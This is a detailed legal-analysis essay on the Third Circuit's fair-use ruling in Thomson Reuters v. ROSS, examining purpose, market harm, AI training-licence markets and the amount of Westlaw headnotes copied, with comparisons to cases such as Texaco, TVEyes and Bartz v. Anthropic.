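It fits the headnotes poorly, however. A builder who must comply with a standard needs its exact words, because a paraphrase is a less reliable guide to what the law requires, but nobody has to comply with a headnote. ROSS did give lawyers access to the law, but it did so by quoting judicial opinions, which it was already free to copy. Bibas had said a year earlier that the public "has no right to Thomson Reuters's parsing of the law."

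According to Brinsa's account of its first-factor reasoning, the panel distinguished Google Books and the software cases. The account does not mention *UpCodes*, but the panel's emphasis on necessity is at least consistent with that decision. *UpCodes* was also decided at an earlier stage of litigation, when the judges had to estimate which side was likely to win, so it could hardly have settled ROSS's appeal on its own.

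### Whether the panel compared the right things

The most serious objection to the panel's reasoning is that the panel compared the two companies' products when it should have compared their uses of the headnotes. Section 107 refers to the purpose and character "of the use". Two products can do the same job even though one was built with copied material that its customers never see. If only the products mattered, Connectix should have lost under the first factor, because its customers wanted to play PlayStation games, just as PlayStation owners did.

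This position rests on a view of what copyright is for. Copyright gives authors an exclusive right in their expression, and the harm it guards against normally occurs when other people receive that expression without paying. A program that converts sentences into 27 numbers does not use them for their style or to learn law, and it passes none of the wording on. Scholars call this non-expressive use. If this counts as a different purpose, it should count even when the resulting product competes with the author's, since copyright gives nobody a right to be free from competition. Judge Bove raised a similar doubt at oral argument.

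One answer is that businesses rarely copy something for its own sake, and a court that considered only the immediate step would excuse too much copying. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), Texaco's scientists had photocopied journal articles to keep for their research. The Second Circuit held that the copying was not fair use, even though the articles never appeared in anything the company sold. The decision shows that keeping copies away from customers is not enough to make copying fair, but it doesn't settle the argument about copies read only by machines, because Texaco's scientists read the articles.

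A better answer comes from how the bulk memos worked. They usually paired a question drawn from a headnote with the passage Westlaw had linked to it, so the program learned to get from a point of law to its source, as a lawyer does by clicking on a headnote. The headnotes therefore served much the same purpose in ROSS's training as they did on Westlaw. Google's indexing of a novel has no such overlap, because novelists don't write to help people find phrases in their books. This answer compares the uses themselves, so it would be the same if ROSS and Westlaw had never competed.

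ROSS could respond that the link between a point of law and a passage is the least protected part of a headnote. On this argument, Thomson Reuters owns at most the wording, which contributed only a convenient way to phrase a question, so the similarity in function concerns something ROSS was largely free to take.

That response weakens the claim that the purposes were the same, but it makes the copying harder to justify. If the program needed only a clear question and a suitable passage, any accurate wording would have worked. Accolade had to copy protected code to learn something unprotected, while LegalEase's drafters could have read the passage and written the question in their own words. The panel's finding on necessity therefore supports its result better than its broad comparison of legal-research platforms does.

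## Whether ROSS's product could replace Westlaw

The panel's finding that the two platforms served the same purpose also weakened ROSS's case on the fourth fair use factor, market effect, because products with the same purpose usually compete for the same customers. But copyright law does not treat every customer lost to a competitor as harm, and ROSS's best argument was that firms left Westlaw for reasons unrelated to the wording of its headnotes.

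### Which losses count

Under *Campbell*, the 2 Live Crew case, a loss counts against fair use when people accept the copy in place of the original. A parody may instead make a song look so ridiculous that people stop buying it, just as a harsh review may empty a theatre. The Supreme Court said that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of loss, because the audience has lost interest in the work and isn't getting it from someone else. Otherwise, authors could use copyright to suppress criticism.

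*Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985) is a clear example of a loss that counts against fair use. *Time* magazine had agreed to pay for the right to print excerpts from former president Gerald Ford's memoir before the book came out. *The Nation* obtained the manuscript and published an article that quoted important passages. *Time* then dropped its excerpts and refused to pay the remaining $12,500, because *The Nation* had already given readers much of what *Time* had paid to publish first.

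A competitor may also win customers with things copyright doesn't cover, such as facts, methods or a lower price. In *Connectix*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that Sony might sell fewer PlayStation consoles once people could play the games on a Macintosh. It still found fair use, because copyright gave Sony no monopoly over devices that play its games. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court told courts to consider "not just the amount but also the source of the loss". It thought much of what Oracle hoped to earn from Android came from the effort programmers had put into learning Java, and Oracle did not own that effort.

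When a law firm leaves Westlaw for a rival that prints Westlaw's headnotes, the loss counts as market harm in the fair use analysis, but losing the firm to a rival with a better search engine normally doesn't. ROSS is hard to classify because it used the headnotes to build its search engine.

### The evidence of competition

Montgomery-Reeves cited four pieces of evidence that the products competed. ROSS ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, it charged prices "in line with" Westlaw's, its executives hoped the product would serve as a substitute, and some law firms switched from Westlaw to ROSS.

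The advertisements show that ROSS expected lawyers to choose between the two products. One that Thomson Reuters cited in its appeal brief read, "ROSS or Westlaw?" The executives' hopes also suggest this, but they are evidence of intent, which does not establish the effects that the fourth factor concerns.

The prices are harder to interpret. Similar prices suggest that ROSS wanted a share of the same research budgets, but Stevens & Lee report that Thomson Reuters called ROSS the cheaper product. If ROSS charged less because it had saved money on its training questions, the copying may have helped it win customers. If it charged about the same, customers probably chose it for the way it searched.

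The firms that switched are the only direct evidence of lost sales. They make it difficult to argue that the products were too different to compete, and ROSS's lawyer had in any case called the company a direct competitor. But the panel's description leaves several things unmeasured:

- how many firms switched, and how much they had been paying Westlaw;
- whether they cancelled Westlaw completely or only bought fewer subscriptions;
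- whether they would otherwise have moved to Lexis, Casetext or another rival;
- why they preferred ROSS.

ROSS could replace only part of what Westlaw sells. A firm that used Westlaw mainly to find cases might have managed with ROSS alone, but one that relied on its treatises could not have.

ROSS also closed before the effect had much time to show, so much of the harm is a prediction. That doesn't defeat Thomson Reuters's argument, because section 107 covers potential markets and a court may consider what would have happened if ROSS had grown.

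This evidence, though limited, was stronger than what the standards organization had in *UpCodes*, the building-codes case that ROSS relied on. Sterne Kessler says that decision depended on the organization's failure to prove that UpCodes had usurped its market, and that Thomson Reuters seemed better able to show concrete harm. The comparison is awkward for ROSS because there was evidence that some of its users had stopped paying for Westlaw, even though ROSS withheld Westlaw's text from them and UpCodes gave its users the organization's actual text.

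### Customers who never saw a headnote

ROSS's main objection can be set out in four steps:

1. The fourth factor counts a lost sale only if the copied expression caused it.
2. ROSS's customers saw passages from public judicial opinions and never saw a headnote.
3. They therefore chose ROSS for its search, its price or its plain-English questions, none of which is Westlaw's expression.
4. So none of the subscriptions Westlaw lost to ROSS counts as harm.

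The second step is true, and ROSS emphasized it to the end. ROSS called its copying "internal use" in the one-sentence summary it filed before oral argument, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World reproduces. Judge Bove was worried about the same point when he said the rivalry seemed disconnected from the use.

*Authors Guild v. Google* supports the first step. Judge Leval accepted that Google's snippets would sometimes lose an author a sale. In his example, a student who finds the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio in a snippet no longer needs the biography. But the year is a fact that nobody owns, so Leval thought that such a loss generally fell outside what copyright protects. ROSS's position was stronger in one respect, because Google, unlike ROSS, showed users a few lines of the copyrighted text.

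Thomson Reuters replied most directly to the third step. It said in its brief that Westlaw's editorial content helps researchers find a "needle in the haystack", and that without it "we would just have the haystack". On this view, customers did benefit from the headnotes, because the headnotes had helped train ROSS's program to choose which passages to put first. If the copied material had improved ROSS's search, better search was not a separate reason for leaving Westlaw.

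This reply is plausible, but it doesn't show that the headnotes' *wording* improved the search. Wording the questions differently would have changed some of the 27 numbers the program used, such as the count of shared words, but it probably would not have made the rankings much worse. One could test this by training the program once on the original memos and once on the same passages with independently written questions, then comparing the rankings. If they were equally good, customers would have gained nothing from Westlaw's wording.

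The panel's answer was broader. As Brinsa summarizes it, Thomson Reuters won the fourth factor because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. On that reasoning, a court looks at what the copier made with the copied material and whether it competes with the owner's product. It doesn't need to know why a particular firm switched. This fits section 107, which refers to the effect "of the use", because a product built through copying can be an effect of the copying. It fits less well with *Google v. Oracle*, which requires a court to consider the source of a loss.

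### A rival that wrote its own questions

Suppose another company hires lawyers to read opinions and write 25,000 questions without looking at Westlaw. It trains the same program, sells the same service and wins the same law firms as customers. Thomson Reuters loses as much Westlaw revenue as it lost to ROSS, but it has no copyright claim because nobody has copied anything.

A company that prepares its own training material would never need a fair-use defence, and it could still take all of Westlaw's customers. The panel's ruling therefore does not give Thomson Reuters a monopoly on legal search. A count of lost customers doesn't measure the harm from copying, which is the difference between what Westlaw lost to ROSS and what it would have lost if ROSS had written its own questions.

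That difference could come from cost, time or quality. If independent questions had doubled the price of the memos, ROSS would have needed another $1 million. As a startup, it might have had to delay its product, charge more or train on fewer examples. Any customers it won from Westlaw by avoiding those problems would be losses caused by the copying. If ROSS could easily have paid the extra money and launched on the same day, the copying might not have caused Westlaw to lose any customers.

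Arguments about how much ROSS needed the headnotes can hurt the side that makes them. Under the first factor, Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS could easily have done without them, but the easier that would have been, the fewer lost sales Thomson Reuters can blame on the copying. To justify the copying, ROSS would want to show that the headnotes were important to its product, but the more important they were, the more likely they helped take customers from Westlaw.

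The Supreme Court said in *Harper & Row* that once a copyright owner shows a reasonably probable causal link between the infringement and lost revenue, the copier must show that the loss would have happened without the copied expression. This rule helps decide which side loses when nobody has measured how much the copying affected revenue. Thomson Reuters could argue that the evidence of switching, together with ROSS's use of headnotes to train the product, established the link. ROSS would then have needed evidence that independently written questions would have produced an equally successful product. Bibas had found in 2025 that ROSS had not offered enough facts to show that Westlaw's markets would be unaffected.

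ROSS could reply that a reasonable jury might find that firms switched because they preferred asking questions in plain English, a feature that did not come from Westlaw. The firms' reasons would be a material fact for trial if a loss counts only when the copied expression caused it. If building a competing substitute is enough, the panel could decide the factor without considering those reasons.

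*Connectix* offers some support for ROSS, since the copier won despite competing with Sony, but Connectix had needed to copy. If the Ninth Circuit had counted Sony's lost console sales against Connectix, Sony could have used its copyright to stop anyone else from making a compatible machine. Counting Thomson Reuters's losses to ROSS gives it no such power, since rivals can train on their own questions. This is the best justification for the panel's result. It explains why the ruling does little damage to competition, but it leaves open how much the copying cost Westlaw.

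Thomson Reuters also made an argument that did not depend on the sales it lost to ROSS. *Campbell* requires courts to consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, and the company applied this to Westlaw in its brief. If every new search company could train on headnotes without paying, Thomson Reuters would bear the cost of the editors while its rivals got part of the benefit, and it might then hire fewer editors. The concern is reasonable, but its size depends on how much money a competitor saves, which is again the difference in cost between copying a headnote and writing a question. Westlaw would still be the only service allowed to show its headnotes to lawyers.

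The missing figures may matter more if the Delaware court reaches damages. Actual damages cover only losses that the infringement caused, so Thomson Reuters would have to explain which customer departures it blames on the copying. It could avoid most of that work by choosing statutory damages, if it qualifies, because a court can award those without proof of a lost sale.

### The market for headnotes and the market for Westlaw

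The two sides also disagreed about which market to examine. Bibas had called the original market "obvious: legal-research platforms", and Thomson Reuters used the same definition on appeal. Brinsa reports that the panel referred to Westlaw's own market, which is consistent with that definition. ROSS sold a legal-research platform, so under this definition it was in the same market as Westlaw.

ROSS's side wanted the court to consider demand for the headnotes themselves. Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms argued in their brief that AI-assisted research does not create a substitute for headnotes. A lawyer who wanted an editor's summary of the points in an opinion would still have to go to Westlaw or another publisher, because ROSS did not provide one. If the market is defined this way, ROSS's product did not compete with Thomson Reuters's work.

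A good textual argument supports the narrower definition. Section 107 refers to the market for "the copyrighted work", and according to Brinsa, the panel treated each headnote as a complete work when it considered how much ROSS had copied. It can look inconsistent to treat a headnote as the work for that purpose and then ask whether ROSS harmed the market for all of Westlaw.

The inconsistency is smaller than it looks, because the market for a work depends on how its owner sells it. Nobody buys a single headnote, and if courts recognized only separate sales, a publisher that sold its work by subscription would have no market to harm. The Second Circuit faced a similar problem in *Texaco*, a case about photocopied journal articles, where it treated each article as a separate work but still considered whether the photocopying had cost the publishers journal subscriptions. It found that evidence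 inconclusive, and the publishers won the factor mainly because of lost licence fees.

*Texaco* also shows why the broader market definition is of limited help to Thomson Reuters. A subscription covers many things, so it is difficult to attribute a cancellation to one part of the service. The headnotes in the ruling are a tiny part of Westlaw, and it is unlikely that any firm subscribed or cancelled because of them. If the market is legal-research platforms, ROSS and Westlaw were competitors, but that does not establish that ROSS won any customer because of the copied headnotes.

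The statute gives Thomson Reuters another way to argue harm, because it mentions the "value of" a work as well as its market. *Fair Use Factor Four*, an article in the Copyright Society's journal, discusses the two terms separately. A headnote could lose value without Westlaw losing a subscriber, for example if competitors could use it to train their own search tools. Thomson Reuters claimed such a loss of value and also argued that it could have charged for the training.

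## Whether there is a market for licences to train AI

Thomson Reuters's claim to lost training fees does not depend on any law firm leaving Westlaw. If the right to sell training licences belongs to the copyright owner, unpaid copying deprives the owner of a fee even when the copier's product competes with nothing the owner sells. The claim could therefore matter to many companies that, unlike ROSS, do not compete with the owners of the works they copy. Thomson Reuters had refused to sell ROSS a licence, which made the claim awkward for it to make.

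### What makes a market "potential"

In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court limited the potential markets that count under the fourth factor to those that creators "would in general develop or license others to develop". Film rights to a novel count even before any studio has made an offer, because novelists ordinarily sell them, but permission to write a hostile review does not, because authors seldom sell it.

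The words "in general" make the test depend on owners of that kind rather than on the particular owner. A novelist who refuses to sell film rights still has a potential market for them. By the same reasoning, an owner can't create a market just by announcing a price for something that such owners don't normally sell.

The Second Circuit drew a similar line in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, where it counted lost licence fees only from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". A claim to lost training fees might rest on any of these:

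- **An existing market.** Owners of similar works already sell training licences, and a court can look at the prices.
- **An emerging market.** There have been some sales of comparable works, and there is a reason to expect owners like the plaintiff to follow.
- **An asserted market.** The only evidence is the owner's statement, made after the copying, that it would have charged.

Thomson Reuters said its market for AI training licences was emerging, according to Stevens & Lee. That assertion should count for very little, since any plaintiff can make one.

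### What the trial judge and the panel found

In 2025, Bibas ruled that "data to train legal AIs" was an obvious potential market. He relied on ROSS's failure to prove that the market did not exist or would not be harmed, and he named no licence, price or likely buyer.

That is difficult to prove. ROSS could have tried to show that legal publishers don't sell their annotations for training, or that developers have no use for them. Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a licence, which supported the first point, but ROSS's request for one undermined the second.

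The market Bibas described is also much wider than the market for headnotes. Data for training legal AI includes public court opinions, contracts and questions that lawyers write from scratch. Thomson Reuters has no right to be paid for most of that material, so growth in the wider market doesn't show that anyone would pay for headnotes.

The panel reportedly made a narrower finding about the market for licensing headnotes to train AI, which Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes it as calling "rapidly developing". According to Mills, the panel also noted that Thomson Reuters was using headnotes to train its own AI products, and held that a lack of licences to other companies did not disprove a market. The article may not be fully reliable, because it also appears to say that the Third Circuit affirmed a ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a California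 case over which that court has no authority. But its point about Thomson Reuters's own products is correct, since Montgomery-Reeves mentioned the training of WestSearch Plus, Westlaw's AI search function, in her account of the facts.

The licensing market was probably an additional reason for the ruling, and Thomson Reuters might well have won without it. The panel also relied on the similarity of the two companies' purposes, and Brinsa attributes the panel's decision on the fourth factor to substitution for Westlaw. Mills therefore goes too far in summarizing the ruling as a rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging.

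A lack of existing licences doesn't show whether a market will develop. Every new market starts with no sales, and a company may need time to decide what to charge. This uncertainty helped Thomson Reuters mainly because ROSS had the burden of proof. A defendant with better evidence, such as testimony from several publishers that they would never license this kind of material, might get a different result under the same rule.

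### WestSearch Plus and the million dollars ROSS spent

Under *Campbell*, an owner may develop a market itself or license others to do so. WestSearch Plus is good evidence that Thomson Reuters was developing a market itself. It shows that headnotes are useful for training a legal search tool, and that Thomson Reuters had thought of using them this way before it found out about ROSS.

A company's use of its own material to train AI is weak evidence of a market for licences. It shows that the material is useful for training, but not that other companies would buy a licence or that the owner would sell one. A company that keeps its training material to itself hopes to make a better product than its rivals. If a rival copies the material, the owner loses that advantage, and customers leave for the rival. Treating that loss as lost licence revenue too would count the same harm twice.

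ROSS's own conduct is better evidence that somebody would pay for legal training data. It asked Thomson Reuters for a licence, then spent $1 million on the bulk memos from LegalEase. Thomson Reuters can argue that LegalEase used Thomson Reuters's property to make the memos and kept the money from selling them.

The sale doesn't show what the headnotes were worth, though, because the $1 million also paid lawyers to find weaker passages, grade them and put the memos together. ROSS would have had no reason to pay more for permission to use the headnotes than they saved it. If memos written without Westlaw would have cost $60 each instead of $40, for example, that limit would have been $20 per memo, or $500,000 for all 25,000.

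### The circularity objection

The usual objection to counting lost licence fees is that the argument assumes its own conclusion:

1. A copier owes a licence fee only if its use is not fair.
2. The owner says the use is not fair because it has lost a licence fee.
3. But it has lost a fee only if the copier owed one, which is what the court is trying to decide.

If courts accepted this reasoning without limits, the fourth factor would favour the copyright owner in every case, even against a reviewer who quoted a novel without paying.

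This problem arises with lost licence fees but not with lost sales. If readers buy a pirated copy of a book instead of the original, the author loses money whatever a court later says about fair use. But the law determines whether there was a licence to sell in the first place. Thomson Reuters's supporters on appeal argued that the trial judge's reasoning was not circular, and their best authority was *Texaco*.

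### How *Texaco* answered it

Texaco employed several hundred research scientists and circulated journals among them. To keep the case manageable, the parties agreed to examine the files of one scientist, Donald Chickering, who had photocopies of eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis*. The publishers could sell permission to photocopy through the Copyright Clearance Center, which collects fees from companies and passes them on to publishers.

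The Second Circuit accepted that counting every unpaid fee would be circular, so it counted only fees from traditional, reasonable or likely markets. It found that photocopying licences met that test because publishers had set up a workable system and other companies were paying to use it. It also wrote that circular reasoning is a problem "only if the availability of payment is conclusive against fair use", and it treated the lost fees as one consideration among several.

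The court reasoned that unauthorized copying is easier to excuse when there is no practical way to pay. The fourth factor therefore depends partly on how easy it is to get a licence. A company that would have to trace thousands of owners to copy a few pages from each has a better excuse than one that could buy a single annual licence.

Judge Dennis Jacobs pointed out in dissent that the photocopying market would become established only if courts rejected Texaco's fair-use defence, yet the majority was relying on that market to reject the defence. The majority's answer reduces this circularity by requiring a court to look for actual buyers and sellers. Some circularity remains because some of those buyers may be paying only to avoid a lawsuit.

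James Gibson, a law professor, described in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007) how licensing expands an owner's rights over time, even though no legislature or court decided that it should. A cautious company buys a licence it may not need, because the fee is small and losing in court would be expensive. Other companies do the same. A court then sees a working market and counts the next unpaid use as harm to it, which gives everyone more reason to buy licences.

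The Second Circuit later narrowed *Texaco*. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher failed to agree on a fee for Grateful Dead concert posters but printed small reproductions of them anyway in an illustrated history of the band. The court found that the book used the posters for a different purpose, as historical evidence. It refused to count the lost fee as market harm, because an owner can't take control of transformative uses by offering to license them. *Texaco* therefore helps an owner most when the copier's purpose is close to the owner's, and the panel saw ROSS's purpose that way.

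### An owner that refuses to sell to a rival

*Texaco* is in one respect a poor match for *Thomson Reuters*, because Texaco could have bought a licence and chose not to, while Thomson Reuters refused ROSS's request for one. If copying is easier to excuse when permission cannot be bought, that refusal should have helped ROSS.

In *Cambridge University Press v. Patton* (2014), a dispute over book excerpts that Georgia State University posted online for students, the Eleventh Circuit reasoned that when a publisher offers no licence for a particular kind of use, it probably expects too little demand to make one worthwhile, so the use does little damage. But that inference doesn't fit Thomson Reuters, which refused ROSS a licence because they were competitors and it expected the use to matter a great deal.

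The best precedent for Thomson Reuters on this point is *Fox News v. TVEyes*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2018. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and let business customers search for words and watch clips of up to ten minutes, for $500 a month. TVEyes said Fox had turned down its request for a licence, but the court considered this irrelevant because failing to agree on a deal doesn't entitle the would-be buyer to copy for free. The court treated TVEyes's success as proof that customers would pay for searchable clips, and held that the service deprived Fox of revenue.

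Like TVEyes, ROSS asked for a licence first, and its own spending showed that the material had commercial value. But TVEyes's customers paid to watch Fox's copyrighted programmes themselves, whereas ROSS's customers never saw a headnote. *TVEyes* shows that being refused a licence doesn't excuse copying, but not how much an owner loses when the copied text stays inside a training system.

A copyright owner can refuse to license its work, so Thomson Reuters didn't have to license ROSS. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the Second Circuit protected the makers of *Seinfeld* from an unauthorized quiz book even though they had shown little interest in publishing such books. It is less clear whether an owner that would never have sold a licence can claim to have lost the fee for it.

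A copyright owner and a competitor that wants to train AI on its work may often be unable to agree on a licence fee. Suppose the headnotes would have saved ROSS $500,000, and Thomson Reuters expected to lose $3 million in subscriptions if ROSS succeeded. Thomson Reuters would demand at least $3 million, and ROSS would offer at most $500,000 unless it expected large profits from the customers it won, so they would not make a deal. The $3 million would be harm from substitution. Thomson Reuters would not have lost a licence fee, because there was no fee both sides would have accepted.

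The market for training licences therefore depends mainly on buyers who don't compete with Westlaw. A company that builds software to check citations might pay to use headnotes, and Thomson Reuters would have less reason to refuse it a licence than to refuse a competitor. ROSS's copying would harm that market if it encouraged such companies to copy headnotes without paying.

The more a buyer's purpose differs from Westlaw's, the more willing Thomson Reuters should be to sell it a licence, but the stronger the buyer's claim that it doesn't need one. A rival like ROSS clearly needs permission under the panel's ruling, but it is also the customer Thomson Reuters is least likely to accept. That leaves buyers whose products are different enough from Westlaw to be safe to license but not different enough to make the copying fair. Developers of general AI models may be among them, depending on how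 courts rule on the training of those models.

### What companies pay for training text

Training licences for other kinds of writing are now common. These agreements give an idea of the sums involved:

| Agreement | Money | What the buyer received |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins and a technology company, 2024 | $5,000 per book, split between author and publisher | Three years' use of certain non-fiction titles for training, if the author agreed |
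| Wiley, an academic publisher, and several AI companies | $40 million in the financial year to April 2025, up from $23 million | Use of books and other academic content |
| *The New York Times* and Amazon, 2025 | Reportedly $20 million to $25 million a year | Use of articles and recipes for training, and for summaries shown to Amazon's customers |

Collective licensing is also developing. The Copyright Clearance Center, whose photocopying licences were a factor in *Texaco*, added AI rights to its annual business licence in 2024, but only for use within the licensed company. In 2025 it announced a separate licence for training AI systems that outside customers would use. That year, Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency also announced a licence for training generative AI. Collective licences cover only works whose owners take part, so these schemes don't show that headnotes can be licensed.

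The largest sum in this area is a settlement, not a licence fee. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, or about $3,100 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and Mills reports that the court gave final approval in July 2026. The judge had already ruled that the training was fair use, and Anthropic was paying over pirated copies, which the settlement also required it to destroy. The amount therefore shows very little about the price of permission to train and much more about the cost of downloading pirated books, although Mills calls the settlement a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material.

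These sums are hard to apply to headnotes. At HarperCollins's rate of $5,000 per work, the 2,243 headnotes in the ruling would have cost ROSS about $11.2 million, more than eleven times what it paid for all its memos. If a typical book has 80,000 words, HarperCollins charged about six cents a word. At that rate, the headnotes would cost about $18,000 in total, even if each ran to the full 130 words or so that Westlaw's guidelines allow. Neither price is realistic, and the gap between them shows that book licences are a poor guide to the value of short legal summaries.

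Legal publishers do license some material to AI companies. In June 2025, LexisNexis agreed to supply its case law and citation-checking service to Harvey, a startup that makes AI tools for lawyers, so that Harvey's customers could get answers based on them. Thomson Reuters has earned money by licensing Reuters news to AI companies. But the LexisNexis deal gives Harvey material to consult when it answers a question, which is different from permission to train a rival search engine on an editor's summaries.

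Many of these agreements also bundle several things a buyer may want, such as clean files, regular updates, the right to display articles or an end to a threatened lawsuit. If an AI company would pay for fresh, well-organized text even when copying is legal, a finding of fair use wouldn't cost the publisher that revenue. Such a finding threatens only the payments the company makes because it thinks the law requires them. The circularity objection applies to those payments, since whether the law requires them is the disputed question. Large totals can't be used to tell how much was paid for each part.

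A further problem is that ROSS's service closed in January 2021, before any of these agreements. They can still support Thomson Reuters, because a potential market may take years to develop and later events are good evidence of whether a forecast was reasonable. They show that owners of text came to sell training rights, but they are much weaker evidence that headnotes were about to be licensed too. Thomson Reuters could have strengthened its case considerably by licensing headnotes to someone other than a rival.

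ROSS would have needed only one contract to license Westlaw's headnotes, because Thomson Reuters owns them all. AI developers often say that they can't negotiate with the owners of millions of books. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the US Copyright Office argued that unlicensed training should count against the copier where licences are available or feasible, but that there is no functioning market to harm where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable. The Office mainly had practical barriers in mind, whereas the only real barrier to licensing the headnotes was that Thomson Reuters did not want to license them to ROSS.

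### Two judges who refused to count lost fees

In June 2025, two federal trial judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other on authors' claims against developers of generative AI. Both refused to count lost licence fees for AI training as market harm.

Judge William Alsup ruled first, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The authors argued that Anthropic had harmed an emerging market for licences to train language models on books. Alsup was willing to assume that such a market could develop, but held that it still was "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit". On his view, evidence of signed deals would not have helped the authors, because they had no legal right to the licence fees.

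Judge Vince Chhabria reached the same result in *Kadrey v. Meta*, relying on the circularity objection that the fourth factor would always favour the owner if courts counted fees for transformative uses. He had more evidence of demand than Bibas did, since Meta's staff had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. They had also found that publishers often didn't hold the rights to sell. Chhabria dismissed the idea that requiring permission would stop AI development, because companies that need books badly enough would find a way to pay for them. He evidently believed that a licensing market was possible, but still thought its loss could not count against a transformative use.

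Both rulings may conflict with the Third Circuit's less than they seem to, because the judges had first found that training a generative model was highly transformative, while the panel thought ROSS's use was barely transformative. *Bill Graham Archives* supports this distinction, because it excludes lost licence fees when a use is transformative and leaves *Texaco* in place for other uses. Neither California judge had to decide whether a copyright owner can claim training fees from a direct competitor with a similar purpose.

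If courts follow that division strictly, lost training fees will rarely change a result. They won't count against a copier whose use is highly transformative, and a copier whose use has no new purpose is already likely to lose. They could matter most in cases like *TVEyes*, where the Second Circuit found the service "somewhat transformative" but still ruled for Fox because Fox had lost revenue.

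## The nature and amount of the copied material, and the weighing of the factors

Both the trial judge, Bibas, and the panel decided the first and fourth factors for Thomson Reuters. The second factor concerns the kind of work ROSS copied, and the third concerns how much of it ROSS copied. Bibas decided these two for ROSS in 2025, but the panel agreed with him only on the second.

### A factual work with some creativity

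Factual works get less protection than creative ones, partly because other people need to reuse facts. Courts are also more likely to excuse copying from a published work than from an unpublished one. In *Harper & Row*, the Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation* and gave heavy weight to the fact that Ford's memoir had not yet been published.

Bibas found that writing headnotes requires editorial judgment but less creativity than a novelist or artist needs to make a work from scratch. The panel took a similar view. Brinsa reports that it considered the headnotes published and largely factual, so the factor slightly favored ROSS.

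This is consistent with the ruling that the headnotes are original, because a work can meet the low standard for originality in *Feist* and still be one of the less creative works that copyright protects. Dale Cendali, representing Thomson Reuters, told the panel that lawyers asked to write headnotes for the same case would probably write different ones. That supports originality, but two journalists would also report the same trial differently, and their reports would still be factual.

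Cendali also relied on the money and time that Thomson Reuters spends on its editors. In *Wall Data v. Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department* (2006), the Ninth Circuit counted a software company's investment against the copier under the second factor. According to the Third Circuit's transcript, Cendali cited a 2026 decision from the Delaware trial court that followed this reasoning, while Judge Bove noted that the Third Circuit had never used it. The argument is weak because spending more money on a telephone directory does not make it less factual. Concern for the editors' future funding belongs under the fourth factor.

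ROSS argued that the second factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, favored it more than slightly. It cited a 2023 decision in which the D.C. Circuit said that this factor strongly supported a group that had posted technical standards online. But governments had incorporated those standards into law, and headnotes have no legal force.

ROSS also complained, wrongly, that Bibas had declared the second factor irrelevant. He found that it favored ROSS but noted that it rarely plays a significant role. *Google v. Oracle* is an exception, since the Supreme Court discussed the second factor first and the functional character of the interface code influenced the rest of its analysis. Headnotes also have a function because they lead lawyers to passages in opinions, but lawyers read them for their content too.

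### What counts as the whole work

The third factor compares the portion used with "the copyrighted work as a whole", so the result depends on what counts as the whole work. ROSS based its figure of 0.08% on 25,000 headnotes, one for each memo, although 25,000 is closer to 0.09% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes.

| If the work is | ROSS copied | Reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| One headnote | Nearly all of it | Each headnote has to make sense by itself |
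| The headnotes for one opinion | 10% if it used one of ten, or nearly all if it used all ten | An editor chooses them together to summarize the opinion |
| Westlaw's 28 million headnotes | 0.008%, counting the 2,243 in the ruling, or 0.08%, counting all 21,787 that Thomson Reuters says ROSS infringed | Thomson Reuters sells them together |
| All of Westlaw | An even smaller share | Thomson Reuters registered its copyright in Westlaw and its content |

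The second row uses an example from the oral argument, a five-page opinion with ten headnotes. The share would vary by opinion.

The registration seems to support the last row. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the registration covers Westlaw and its content, including the headnotes, the Key Number System and the synopses at the start of opinions. Before the 2023 ruling, ROSS had argued that Westlaw had a single registration for hundreds of thousands of headnotes and key numbers, so copying a few thousand was not enough to infringe. Bibas said ROSS had bet "a good chunk of its infringement defense" on Westlaw's registration as a compilation.

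But an owner can register many works together for convenience. In *Educational Testing Services v. Katzman*, the case about copied test questions, the Third Circuit held that registering material as a compilation does not by itself leave the individual parts unprotected. Thomson Reuters's registrations also date from 1981 to 2019, so they do not clearly identify a single work. Bibas accepted in 2025 that the company could base its case on individual headnotes, provided a jury decides which of them the registrations cover.

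The panel chose the smallest unit, the individual headnote. According to Brinsa, it said that each headnote is a complete work in itself and was not persuaded by the 0.08% figure. The editors' guidelines support that choice because they require each headnote to stand alone.

ROSS relied mainly on *Google v. Oracle* to argue that the copying should be measured against a larger unit. Google had copied virtually all the declaring code for 37 packages of Java functions, but this was only 0.4% of the 2.86 million lines in the whole interface. The Supreme Court preferred the comparison with the whole interface because declaring code exists to call up the other lines, which Google had not copied. A headnote depends much less on the rest of Westlaw than declaring code does on those other lines.

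Both sides switched between the single headnote and a larger body of material as the unit of comparison when it suited them. ROSS's lawyer, Mark Davies, told the panel that the copyrighted work was the headnote when he discussed the market, but compared the copying with all 28 million headnotes when he discussed the amount. Thomson Reuters complained that ROSS had taken thousands of headnotes "in their entirety", and then described the editorial content as the heart of Westlaw.

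Even a tiny share can be too much if it includes the most important part. *The Nation* quoted only about 300 words from Ford's 200,000-word manuscript, or 0.15%, but the Supreme Court held that it had taken the heart of the book. Bibas reasoned that if 300 words could be the heart of a memoir, several thousand headnotes could be the heart of Westlaw. The copying from Westlaw may also have involved far more words. If all 2,243 headnotes were about 130 words long, roughly the limit in the guidelines, they would total about 290,000 words, more than Ford's entire manuscript.

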